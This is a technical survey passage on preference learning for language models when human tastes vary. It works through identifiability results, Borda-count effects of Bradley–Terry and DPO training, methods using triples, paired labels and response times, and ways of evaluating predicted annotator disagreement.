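A developer who wants a single policy may not need the whole mix of tastes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that this policy should maximise the average reward across user types. Choices determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 10 to all of one type's rewards doesn't change how the average ranks responses, but it can change the ranking under other rules, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off type.

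The average taste looks like a promising target because β and −β contribute to it with opposite signs, so it depends only on the difference between how common the two are, which choices reveal. This is why Ge and colleagues need only one label per person to identify the average. In their main model, each person always makes the same choice in a given comparison, and everyone's weight vector has the same length. A person then chooses B whenever the feature difference d points within 90 degrees of their own taste, and the average of all those directions points along that taste. Averaging every possible direction, weighted by the share of people who choose B, therefore gives the population's average taste, up to a known constant factor. Choices don't reveal the spread of tastes because it depends on squares, which are the same for β and −β.

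Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn from anonymous labels which response has the higher average reward. They don't assume that tastes share a common scale or that the developer can ask about every direction. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and any other model in which choice probabilities change continuously with rewards. The table shows that the problem remains even if the developer knows there are two types, making up 60% and 40% of the population.

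| Reward gap (B minus A) for 60% of people | Reward gap for 40% | Vote share for B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 | 0.536 | −0.40 |
| +1 | −1.14 | 0.536 | +0.14 |

In both populations, 53.6% of labels favour B. The average reward favours A in one population and B in the other, so any method that always picks the same response for this vote share will be wrong in one of them.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain that collecting one label from each of many people reveals the average of σ(gap), but the developer wants the average gap. The logistic function σ flattens out, so doubling a gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability of choosing B only from 0.88 to 0.98. Strong preferences therefore count for less in the vote share than in the average reward.

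If the developer knew how much reward gaps varied between people, they could partly correct for this flattening. Suppose half of people have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2. The average gap is 1, but the vote share is 0.69, the same as if everyone had a gap of 0.80. A developer who knew that the variance was 1 would know to raise the estimate. But Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method that minimises a total loss over anonymous labels, as almost all training does, can reliably estimate this variance. Developers can instead estimate it from pairs of labels from the same person, and response times provide another way to estimate the average gap.

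A developer who can identify annotators can give some people's labels more weight than others'. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that if each person's weight can also vary by comparison, Bradley–Terry training can recover any weighted average of people's tastes. When labels are anonymous, at most one set of feature weights can reproduce the vote shares exactly, whichever comparisons the developer chooses.

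### What ordinary training finds

Instead of the average reward, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts, or average vote shares, under the conditions given earlier. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give a short proof. Training raises a response's reward if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. At the best fit, actual and predicted wins therefore match for every response i:

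sum over j of P(i beats j) = sum over j of σ(r_i − r_j)

If response i has a higher reward than response k, the model predicts that i will do better than k against every other response, and that i is more likely to win when the two are compared directly. The right-hand side is therefore larger for i, so the left-hand side must be too, which means i has the higher Borda count. Shirali and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy.

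The Borda count and the average reward rank responses in the same order if everyone shares one reward function, but their rankings can diverge when tastes vary. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader and three summary lengths.

| Summary | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Reward for type C | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |
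| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.503 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.498 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, because it narrowly beats each of the others. This shows that the Borda count can favour bland responses.

The Borda count also depends on how often each response appears in the dataset. In another of their examples, one type scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and an equally common type scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, and DPO prefers it when the third response makes up 2% of the responses in the data. Raising that share to 4% makes DPO prefer the first response, which does better against the third than the second does. Neither type's preferences have changed, and unlimited labels wouldn't change the outcome.

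To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings and checked whether changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking. It could on 306 questions (20%), and on 136 of these the top answer changed. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling weight between answers was enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers ordered from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The third answer ranked first by Borda count, although it was no group's first choice, while the last had the highest average reward. These rewards are estimates from a choice model, so the comparison doesn't establish which answer truly had the highest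 average.

Ordinary training can still be fairly accurate despite the impossibility result. Using Anthropic's dialogue data, Shirali and colleagues simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, but a DPO policy agreed on only 67.4%. When the training data had labels on which all three types agreed, these figures rose to 93.9% and 71.7%.

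### Limits on each response's support

Vote shares can't reveal how many people have a given response as their favourite, but they do limit that number. Anyone whose favourite is a prefers a to b and also prefers a to c. If only 30% of people prefer a to c, no more than 30% can have a as their favourite, however well it does against b. Kim and colleagues write this limit as

w_i ≤ u_i, where u_i is the lowest vote share of response i against any other response

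and w_i is the fraction of people who rank response i first.

Two different populations can both produce vote shares of two thirds for response a over b, a over c and b over c. One is divided equally among the rankings abc, bac and cab. In the other, two thirds of people rank the responses abc and one third rank them cba.

| Response | Favourite, three equal groups | Favourite, two groups | Upper limit u | Kim and colleagues' policy |
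|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

At most a third of people can favour b and at most a third c, so at least a third must favour a. The true fraction who favour a is between one third and two thirds, and each extreme occurs in one of the two populations.

The policy in the last column produces each response with a probability proportional to its limit. Here the limits add up to 4/3, so the probability for a is (2/3)/(4/3), or 1/2. The share of people whose favourite is a given response never exceeds that response's limit, so the policy produces each response with a probability of at least 1/(4/3), or 75%, of that share. With only two responses, the policy reproduces the vote shares, whereas a policy that maximised reward without a penalty would always produce the more popular response, even if it won by 51% to 49%.

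The guarantee gets weaker with more responses. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on vote shares can always give every response more than 2/M of its fair probability, where M is the number of responses. If people split evenly between every pair of ten responses, the safest policy produces each one 10% of the time. But one of them could be the favourite of half the population and the last choice of the other half. Its fair probability would then be 50%, and the policy would give it only a fifth of that.

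Such a policy's choices are also less popular overall. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A reward-maximising policy beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time but gave no probability to some people's favourites. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time but gave every film at least 49% of its fair probability. An adjustable version moves gradually towards the film with the highest limit, which raises its win rate but makes it less proportional. The limits were loose, averaging 0.19, while the true fractions must average 0.05 because they add up to 1 across 20 films.

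The benefit was less consistent when Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated preferences. For groups that wanted friendly or unfriendly replies, the lowest fraction of fair probability was 0.50 with the proportional method and 0.38 with DPO. For groups that wanted answers suited to a primary school pupil or a PhD student, it was 0.14 with the proportional method and 0.13 with DPO. GPT-4.1 both simulated the preferences and classified the replies, which may have added errors to these figures.

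The limit assumes that everyone has a fixed ranking and follows it. Suppose everyone's favourite is a, but people waver and choose it over b only 73% of the time. The formula would then imply that at most 73% of people favour a, when the true figure is 100%. Sampling error can also make the limit too low, because the limit uses the lowest of several estimates. If a response's true vote share against each of ten others is 50%, and the estimates are independent with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the lowest will be about 42% on average. A typical preference dataset has only one pair of responses for each prompt, so a developer would have to predict most of the vote shares by pooling data across prompts.

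### Ideal points on a line

Stronger assumptions about how tastes vary can narrow the possibilities further. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) assumes, as Wang and colleagues do, that each person prefers the response closer to their ideal point in a space of features. Each person labels only one comparison, which is too little to recover anyone's ideal point but may be enough to recover the distribution of ideal points.

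For any two responses, the points equally far from both form a boundary that separates people who prefer one from people who prefer the other. A response's vote share is the fraction of people on its side. The boundaries for all the pairs divide the space into regions, and everyone in the same region ranks the responses in the same order. In *Learning Preference Distributions From Pairwise Comparisons*, an earlier version of the work, Tatli and colleagues therefore aim to learn how many people are in each region, not where they are within it.

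If responses differ only in length, this is easy. Suppose a brief, a medium and a long reply have lengths of 0, 1 and 3 on some scale. The boundaries are at the midpoints between them:

| Comparison | Boundary | Vote share for the shorter reply |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or medium | 0.5 | 40% |
| Brief or long | 1.5 | 55% |
| Medium or long | 2.0 | 70% |

Forty per cent of people have an ideal length below 0.5, 15% are between 0.5 and 1.5, another 15% are between 1.5 and 2, and 30% are above 2. Therefore 40% favour the brief reply, 30% the medium reply and 30% the long reply. Kim and colleagues' limit would only show that at most 60% favour the medium reply. The ideal-point model gives an exact answer because it rules out the two of the six rankings that put the medium reply last, since the medium reply is always closer to a person's ideal length than one of the other two.

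Adding a second feature, such as warmth, can bring the ambiguity back. If the three replies no longer lie on a straight line, the boundaries between them meet at a point and divide the plane into six regions, one for each ranking. Three vote shares can't determine how many people are in each region. As Kim and colleagues explain, Tatli and colleagues prove that the full distribution of rankings can't be recovered when the space has enough dimensions to allow every ranking.

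## Whether a richer answer from each annotator removes the ambiguity

Anonymous choices between two responses don't determine the mix of tastes, because opposite tastes cancel out. One way around this is to assume more about people, for example that they all share a preference. Another is to collect more from each annotator, who could choose among three responses instead of two or label a second comparison under the same identifier. The interface could also record how long each choice took. Unlike repeat labels, these methods don't require anyone to judge the same comparison twice, but each depends on a model of how people choose.

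### Choosing the best of three

The Bradley–Terry model extends naturally to three responses. The probability of choosing each one is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(choose 1) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃))

In all three populations described earlier, the share of people who like brevity is 40 percentage points higher than the share who like detail. When annotators choose between a brief and a medium reply, the brief one gets 66% of the votes in each population. The table shows what happens if we add a long reply that differs from the medium one as much as the brief one does.

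| Like brevity | Like detail | Don't care | Choose brief | Choose medium | Choose long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 20% |

People who care about length rarely choose the medium reply, whether they prefer short or long ones, while people who don't care choose it a third of the time. The medium reply's share of the choices therefore shows how many people care about length.

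The algebra is simplest when the responses are nearly equal. Suppose a person's reward for one response exceeds the reward for each rival by a small amount z. The probability of choosing that response is approximately

1/2 + z/4 with one rival

1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 with two rivals

Averaging over a population replaces z with its average and z² with the average of the squares. If half the people have z and half have −z, the average of z is zero but the average of z² is not. With one rival, z² and all other even powers are missing. With two rivals, the later terms also provide the averages of z³, z⁴ and so on.

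Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved that such choices can reveal the whole taste distribution. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models. They again assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with personal weights β. Even if each person makes only one choice, unlimited data fit only one distribution of β under these conditions:

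1. People choose among at least three responses.
2. People's weights are unrelated to the features of the responses they see.
3. The features of each response can take any value in some region around zero.
4. The moments m_l, which are the averages of the length of β raised to the power l, are finite and don't grow too fast. Formally, the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite.

The fourth condition ensures that the moments determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy it. The third condition is much weaker than the corresponding one in Gautier and Kitamura's method for pairs, though it still excludes yes-or-no features. The second condition is likely to fail if annotators write their own prompts.

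The theorem also relies heavily on the formula for individual choices. If three replies each get a third of the votes, everyone may be choosing at random, or three equal groups may each firmly prefer a different reply. A developer can distinguish these cases only by assuming that each person's choices change with the features as the formula predicts. If people tend to compromise by picking the medium reply, it would get more votes, and the population would look more indifferent than it is.

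Even when the conditions hold, the signal can be very weak. If half of people have a z of 1 and half have −1, the response gets 36.6% of the votes instead of 33.3%. It takes about 850 choices for that difference to be twice its standard error. If the values are 0.25 and −0.25, it takes about 170,000. Each choice also takes more work, because the annotator has to read three responses.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the third option on their simulated users with opposite personalities. The table shows how often the trained models predicted each user type's choices, and the average weighted by the size of each type.

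| Method | One type (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Unrelated type (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 52% | 55% | 65% | 58% |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58% | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Separate models, with types known | 76% | 77% | 71% | 74% |

The third phrase helped with the two opposed types but not with the unrelated one. A single model for everyone also averaged 58%, so the richer choices closed only about 15% of the gap between a model that ignores types and one that knows them. Part of this gain may not have come from identifying types, since a choice among three phrases shows that the chosen phrase was preferred to two others instead of one.

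### When three responses are not enough

The theorem depends on features that recur across responses. Without them, even complete rankings of three responses aren't enough to identify two types of annotator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *MoPLEx* with two populations, each split equally between two rankings.

| Population | Half of people | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
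| 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

Suppose A and B differ only in length, and C and D only in warmth. The two populations differ in whether the people who like brevity also like warmth. No set of three responses contains both pairs, so any three responses produce the same rankings in both populations. Rankings of all four would distinguish the populations. If responses share features, a developer could instead include a response that is both brief and warm in a set of three.

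The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by repeatedly using the formula above to choose the best remaining response. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that a mixture of k such models is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer responses. Identifying two types therefore requires rankings of at least four responses, and identifying three requires at least six.

Li, Wang and colleagues try to lengthen the rankings without giving annotators more work. They generate extra responses with a language model that has had no preference training and place them all below the ones that annotators ranked. They prove that this can make the types identifiable. In their experiments, tripling the length of the rankings improved performance by 4.6%. But no annotator judged the extra responses. A ranking model placed about 81% of them below the original ones, so the assumption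 was wrong for a substantial minority.

### Correlated utilities

Instead of describing responses by their features, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, directly model which responses appeal to the same people. Each person has a utility for each of n responses and chooses the one with the highest. Across the population, the utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. For two responses,

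P(i beats j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j) / √(Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij))

If the means are equal, the vote share is 0.5 whatever the covariances are, so pairs contain no information about correlation. If the means differ, the covariances affect the vote shares, but the model still has n − 2 more unknowns than there are pairs, even after fixing the arbitrary zero point and scale of the utilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit the same vote shares.

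Choices among three responses supply the information that pairwise choices lack. Suppose a grieving user could receive two religious replies or a secular one, and the utilities of all three have the same mean and variance. Annotators split evenly on every pair, whether or not the utilities are correlated. If the utilities are uncorrelated, each reply wins a third of the three-way choices. If only the utilities of the two religious replies are correlated, at 0.9, the secular reply wins 45% and each religious one 27.5%, because people who like one religious reply tend to like the other and split their choices between them.

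The proof that triples suffice is geometric. Only differences between utilities affect choices, so with three responses each person is a point in a plane. Three lines, one for each pair, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. We can rescale the plane so that the cloud of people is round. The vote shares on pairs determine how far the centre of the cloud is from each line, and the shares of people in the slices determine the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the means and covariances. With more responses, we can put sets of three that share a pair on the same scale.

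The proof needs the share of people with each ranking, but a best-of-three choice shows only the winner. Choices between pairs fill the gap:

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j beats k) − P(j is the best of three)

A developer therefore needs both kinds of choice, or full rankings of three.

To estimate every mean and covariance for n responses to within ε, the method needs a number of rankings that grows roughly as n²/ε². The bound also contains a factor of γ^(−24), where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three responses. Since γ can't exceed 1/6, this factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is useless for planning a dataset. The lower bound is more informative, and implies that a developer needs every pair of responses to appear together in about 300 rankings to be more than 95% sure that every covariance is within 0.0125 of its true value. For 100 responses, that is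 about 500,000 rankings. In a typical preference dataset, two responses appear together only once, so the covariances would have to come from a model of the responses' features.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well different models predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The table gives the median accuracy in simulations. The first model is the multi-response version of Bradley–Terry and ignores correlations.

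| Simulated population | One reward function | Normal model, pairs | Normal model, triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, no correlation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal means, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different means, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When the means were equal, the model trained on pairs could find correlations that didn't exist, and its results depended on its starting point.

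On real preferences, the benefits nearly disappeared. The researchers converted people's ratings or rankings of films, jokes and sushi into choices and ran 16 tests. The normal model almost always did better when trained on triples than on pairs, by up to five percentage points. But even then, to the nearest percentage point, it beat the single reward function in only one test, tied in 14 and lost in one. Its win, by 68% to 66%, was on the only dataset in which every person had ranked every item. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute these results to differences in average popularity, which they say dominate the datasets.

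Correlations were more useful for choosing a menu. The two-item sushi menu chosen using the single reward function had two kinds of tuna, which tend to appeal to the same people. The menu chosen using the normal model trained on triples had sea urchin, which divides opinion, in place of one tuna, and more people found their favourite on it. A developer choosing several replies to offer users faces the same kind of choice.

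The normal distribution is the key assumption. It has a single peak, so it would misrepresent a population with two firm camps and nobody in between. The utilities also include momentary wavering. If someone's mood affects several responses at once, the model may incorrectly represent this as a lasting link between tastes.

### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues keep ordinary two-way choices but use pairs of linked labels. Their aim is to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, so that they can correct for the way vote shares understate strong preferences. The method works as follows:

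1. Collect pairs of different comparisons that the same person has labeled.
2. Train a joint model J to read both comparisons and predict the probability that the person chose B in both.
3. Give J the same comparison twice. Its output, J₁, estimates the average of p_h(x)².
4. Give J the comparison and a copy with the two responses swapped. Its output, J₂, estimates the average of p_h(x)(1 − p_h(x)).
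5. Estimate the variance of the reward gap as

V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(m)²

Here m is the average reward gap and σ′(m) is the slope of the logistic function at m. J₁ + J₂ is the vote share, so the numerator is exactly the persistent disagreement v(x). The denominator converts it from a variance of probabilities to a variance of rewards.

Consider again the population in which half of people have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 2. J₁ is 0.513 and J₂ is 0.177, which gives a persistent disagreement of 0.036. The slope at the average gap of 1 is 0.197, so V is 0.94, close to the true variance of 1. Shirali and colleagues then replace the usual formula for the vote share with

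p(x) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In the example, this raises the estimated average gap from 0.80 to about 1.01.

The approximation is much worse when tastes vary widely. If 60% of people have a gap of +2 and 40% have a gap of −4, the true variance is 8.6, but the formula gives 3.1 even with a perfect joint model and the correct average.

The method needs only a second label from each annotator, although the developer has to record who gave it. The crucial assumption is that J can generalise. It learns from pairs of different comparisons, but the formula needs its prediction for a comparison paired with itself, which is in effect a prediction of what a repeat label would show. If tastes change with the subject in ways that J hasn't learned, that prediction will be wrong. Anything temporary that affects both labels, such as fatigue during one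 session, will also look like a lasting taste.

The researchers tested this correction only in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a middle group of responses, although the average reward was highest for two groups on either side. The correction shifted the policy towards those two groups. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the policy even closer to the best one.

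### Labels from every type of user

The rise from 89.6% to 93.9% in agreement with the average reward came from a different and much more demanding setting, in which Shirali and colleagues assumed that every type of user labels every comparison and trained only on comparisons where all the types agreed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a type chooses B are e raised to the power of its reward gap. Among unanimous votes, the odds of B are the product of the types' individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of the types' gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

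For example, suppose three types have gaps of 3, −1 and −1. All three choose B 6.9% of the time and A 2.5% of the time. Before rounding, the ratio of these rates is e, and its logarithm correctly gives a sum of 1 and an average gap of 1/3. But the method discards the other 91% of votes, where the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains a policy directly and reliably finds the best one must discard such votes.

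In the experiment, the researchers drew new labels for each comparison from all three simulated types until all three agreed. In the example above, that would take about 11 rounds, or 32 labels, for a single comparison. The improvement therefore doesn't show what a developer would gain from a fixed number of labels. The method also requires knowing every annotator's type. A less wasteful alternative, which Shirali and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores and use the result to relabel the data.

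### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to estimate the average preference from anonymous annotators who each label a single comparison. It relies on the drift–diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence until they reach a decision. The total starts at zero, fluctuates randomly and drifts at speed v, the person's reward gap between B and A. The person chooses B when the total reaches a boundary b, or A when it reaches −b. A more cautious person has a higher boundary.

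The probability of choosing B is σ(2bv), so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The average decision time is (b/v) tanh(bv). The results below use a boundary of b = 1.

| Drift v | Probability of choosing B | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

If half of people have a drift of 2 and half have −2, the vote share is 50%, the same as if everyone were indifferent. But people in the divided population take about half as long to decide.

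The estimator multiplies each label, coded as 1 if the person chose B and −1 if they chose A, by a weight that depends on the response time. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 3.0 for a decision at time 0.25, 1.0 at time 0.5, 0.16 at time 1 and almost zero at time 2. For any person, the expected value of this product is exactly v, so the average over many people approaches the population's average preference, however varied their tastes are.

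A developer won't know the boundary but can estimate it from how rare very fast decisions are, since the total takes longer to reach a distant boundary. The paper proves that the estimated average still approaches the true one. It also proves this when rewards are weighted sums of features and people label different comparisons. In that case, a linear regression of the weighted labels on the feature differences gives the average taste. These results don't cover the spread of tastes or how many types of people there are.

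In simulations, the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate stopped falling as more labels were added, while the error of the response-time estimate kept falling. The paper's one test with real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The target was the average of the participants' individual Bradley–Terry estimates. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target (an angle of roughly 4 degrees), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 (roughly 7 degrees) for ordinary training. Both methods came close to the target, but there were only two features to estimate. These choices also take far less reading than a comparison of two chatbot replies.

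Recording times adds no work for annotators. The method depends on everyone having the same boundary, so that equal speed implies equally strong preferences. Suppose two people have a drift of 0.5, but the first has a boundary of 1 and the second, who is more cautious, has a boundary of 2. The first takes 0.9 units of time on average and the second takes 3.0. If boundaries vary, the estimated boundary converges to the lowest one in the population, and the cautious person's slow choices get almost no weight. A developer can estimate separate boundaries for known groups, such as people using different interfaces, but not for individuals who each give one label.

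Reading time causes a similar problem. The paper shows how to remove a delay that is the same for every choice, but leaves delays that vary at random to future work. Long replies take longer to read, so they would make people look undecided unless the model accounted for reply length. Careless clicks make people look decided. With a boundary of 1, a click at time 0.1 has a weight of 9, as much as nine considered choices at time 0.5. Very fast clicks would also distort the estimated boundary.

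*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption, that each annotator's faster choices usually reflect stronger preferences. It ranks each annotator's comparisons by speed and trains a reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. The method requires annotator identifiers. It produces a single reward function, so it doesn't recover the average or the mix of tastes. With simulated response times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

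The method performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, possibly because annotators also rated the strength of each preference, judged several separate qualities and explained their choices, all of which added to the recorded times. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary training, which could easily have been chance. Using the level of agreement among the four annotators of each comparison raised it by 3.0 points, but this requires more than one label per comparison.

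## Whether predicted disagreement matches human disagreement

With only one label per comparison, researchers can't tell how close a model's forecast is to the vote share on an individual comparison. To test this directly, they need several people to label each comparison in a set that the model didn't train on, so they can compare the forecasts with how those people split.

### Scoring a forecast against a few votes

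The simplest measure is the average absolute or squared gap between the forecast and the observed share. If four of five annotators choose B, a forecast of 0.6 has an absolute error of 0.2.

Calibration error is a less strict measure, because it compares only averages over groups of comparisons with similar forecasts. Some calibration tests treat the majority's choice as the correct answer. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that under such a test, a model with 100% confidence in the majority's choice has no calibration error on a comparison that splits 60 to 40, even though it predicts no disagreement.

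Other measures test only whether a model can detect divided comparisons. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen divided comparison gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Ni and colleagues use a variance correlation, which is the correlation between q(1 − q) and p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the observed share. It ignores which response people prefer, so a forecast of 0.2 counts as correct when the observed share is 0.8.

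All these measures are less reliable when the observed share comes from only three to five people. The table shows how often everyone would agree by chance.

| True vote share | 3 labels | 4 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 66% | 59% | 35% |

Even a perfect forecast will appear wrong when it is scored against only a few labels. If the true share is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average absolute error of 0.19 against four labels. For squared error, using m labels adds p(1 − p)/m on average, where p is the true share. A researcher can estimate and subtract this amount by averaging f(1 − f)/(m − 1) across comparisons, where f is the observed share. Absolute error and AUROC have no equally simple correction.

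Noise also limits how well any model can detect disagreement. Suppose half of comparisons have a true share of 0.6 and half have 0.9, and a comparison counts as divided if at least one of four annotators dissents. A model that predicted every true share exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.76 and a variance correlation of 0.54.

*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (Bakshi, Wang and Shahid, 2026) estimates this kind of limit by simulation. Ten people voted on each of 24 pairs of charts. For each pair, the researchers repeatedly drew a true split that was plausible given the votes, then sampled ten new votes from it. The typical distance between the new votes and the real ones shows how well a perfectly calibrated model could be expected to do.

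### Divided comparisons and standard reward models

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of reward models on real disagreement. It was accompanied by the release of individual annotations for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously been published only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five annotators each, who scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

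They called a comparison divided if annotators preferred different responses, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Divided comparisons made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divided comparisons and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per comparison.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
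| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual tastes, not annotation errors. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace was a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. But they inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, and no annotator judged the same comparison twice. Annotators may often disagree about length without each having a stable preference about it.

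They next trained Bradley–Terry reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, on either the majority's choice or every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. On agreed comparisons, no annotator preferred the response that the majority rejected.

| Dataset and training labels | Agreed | Divided | Mostly ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
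| MultiPref, all labels | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The models were about as confident on comparisons where annotators disagreed as on those where they agreed. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence overall, but hardly widened the difference in confidence between the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues then tried models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One was the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which learns only from which response each annotator chose. Zhang and colleagues' own version also learns from the strength of each preference. It uses the gap between the two scores to predict how many annotators will call the comparison a tie, prefer a response slightly or prefer it significantly. It also allows an annotator's scores for the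 two responses to be correlated. A third model, used only for HelpSteer2, predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The table gives the AUROC for detecting divided comparisons.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, choices only | 0.55 | 0.57 |
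| Mean and variance, with strengths | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | not tested | 0.65 |

The best distributional models improved on Bradley–Terry by about 0.16. The two test sets contain only 178 and 147 divided comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The best results are therefore clearly better than guessing. These models would still misclassify many comparisons, although noise in the human labels makes a perfect score unattainable.

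### Newer reward models

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that doubling every mean and standard deviation in such models leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either.

Their solution is to collect judgements of individual responses against two fixed standards. Suppose the standards correspond to scores of −1 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the lower standard while 50% place it above the higher one. Under a normal distribution, the higher standard is at the mean and the lower one is one standard deviation below it, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

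In the experiments, however, another reward model or a language model supplied these judgements. The extra labels may therefore have improved the results by passing on that model's estimates of quality, without measuring human disagreement. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, for models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote fractions | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Two standards, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
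|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.239 |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.267 | 0.285 | 0.246 |

Training on majority labels made the forecasts worse on both datasets. Even the better models provided little information about preferences in the new dataset, since a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 0.25.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. The model turns random noise into a score in several steps, guided by the prompt and response. Repeating this with different noise gives a distribution of scores that can have several peaks.

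In a comparison with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, the predicted distributions for helpfulness were on average 0.80 points from the actual ones, on a scale from 0 to 4. Predicting the same overall distribution for every response gave an average distance of 1.03. For correctness, the model did better than this baseline on the same measure (0.85 compared with 1.02) but slightly worse on two others.

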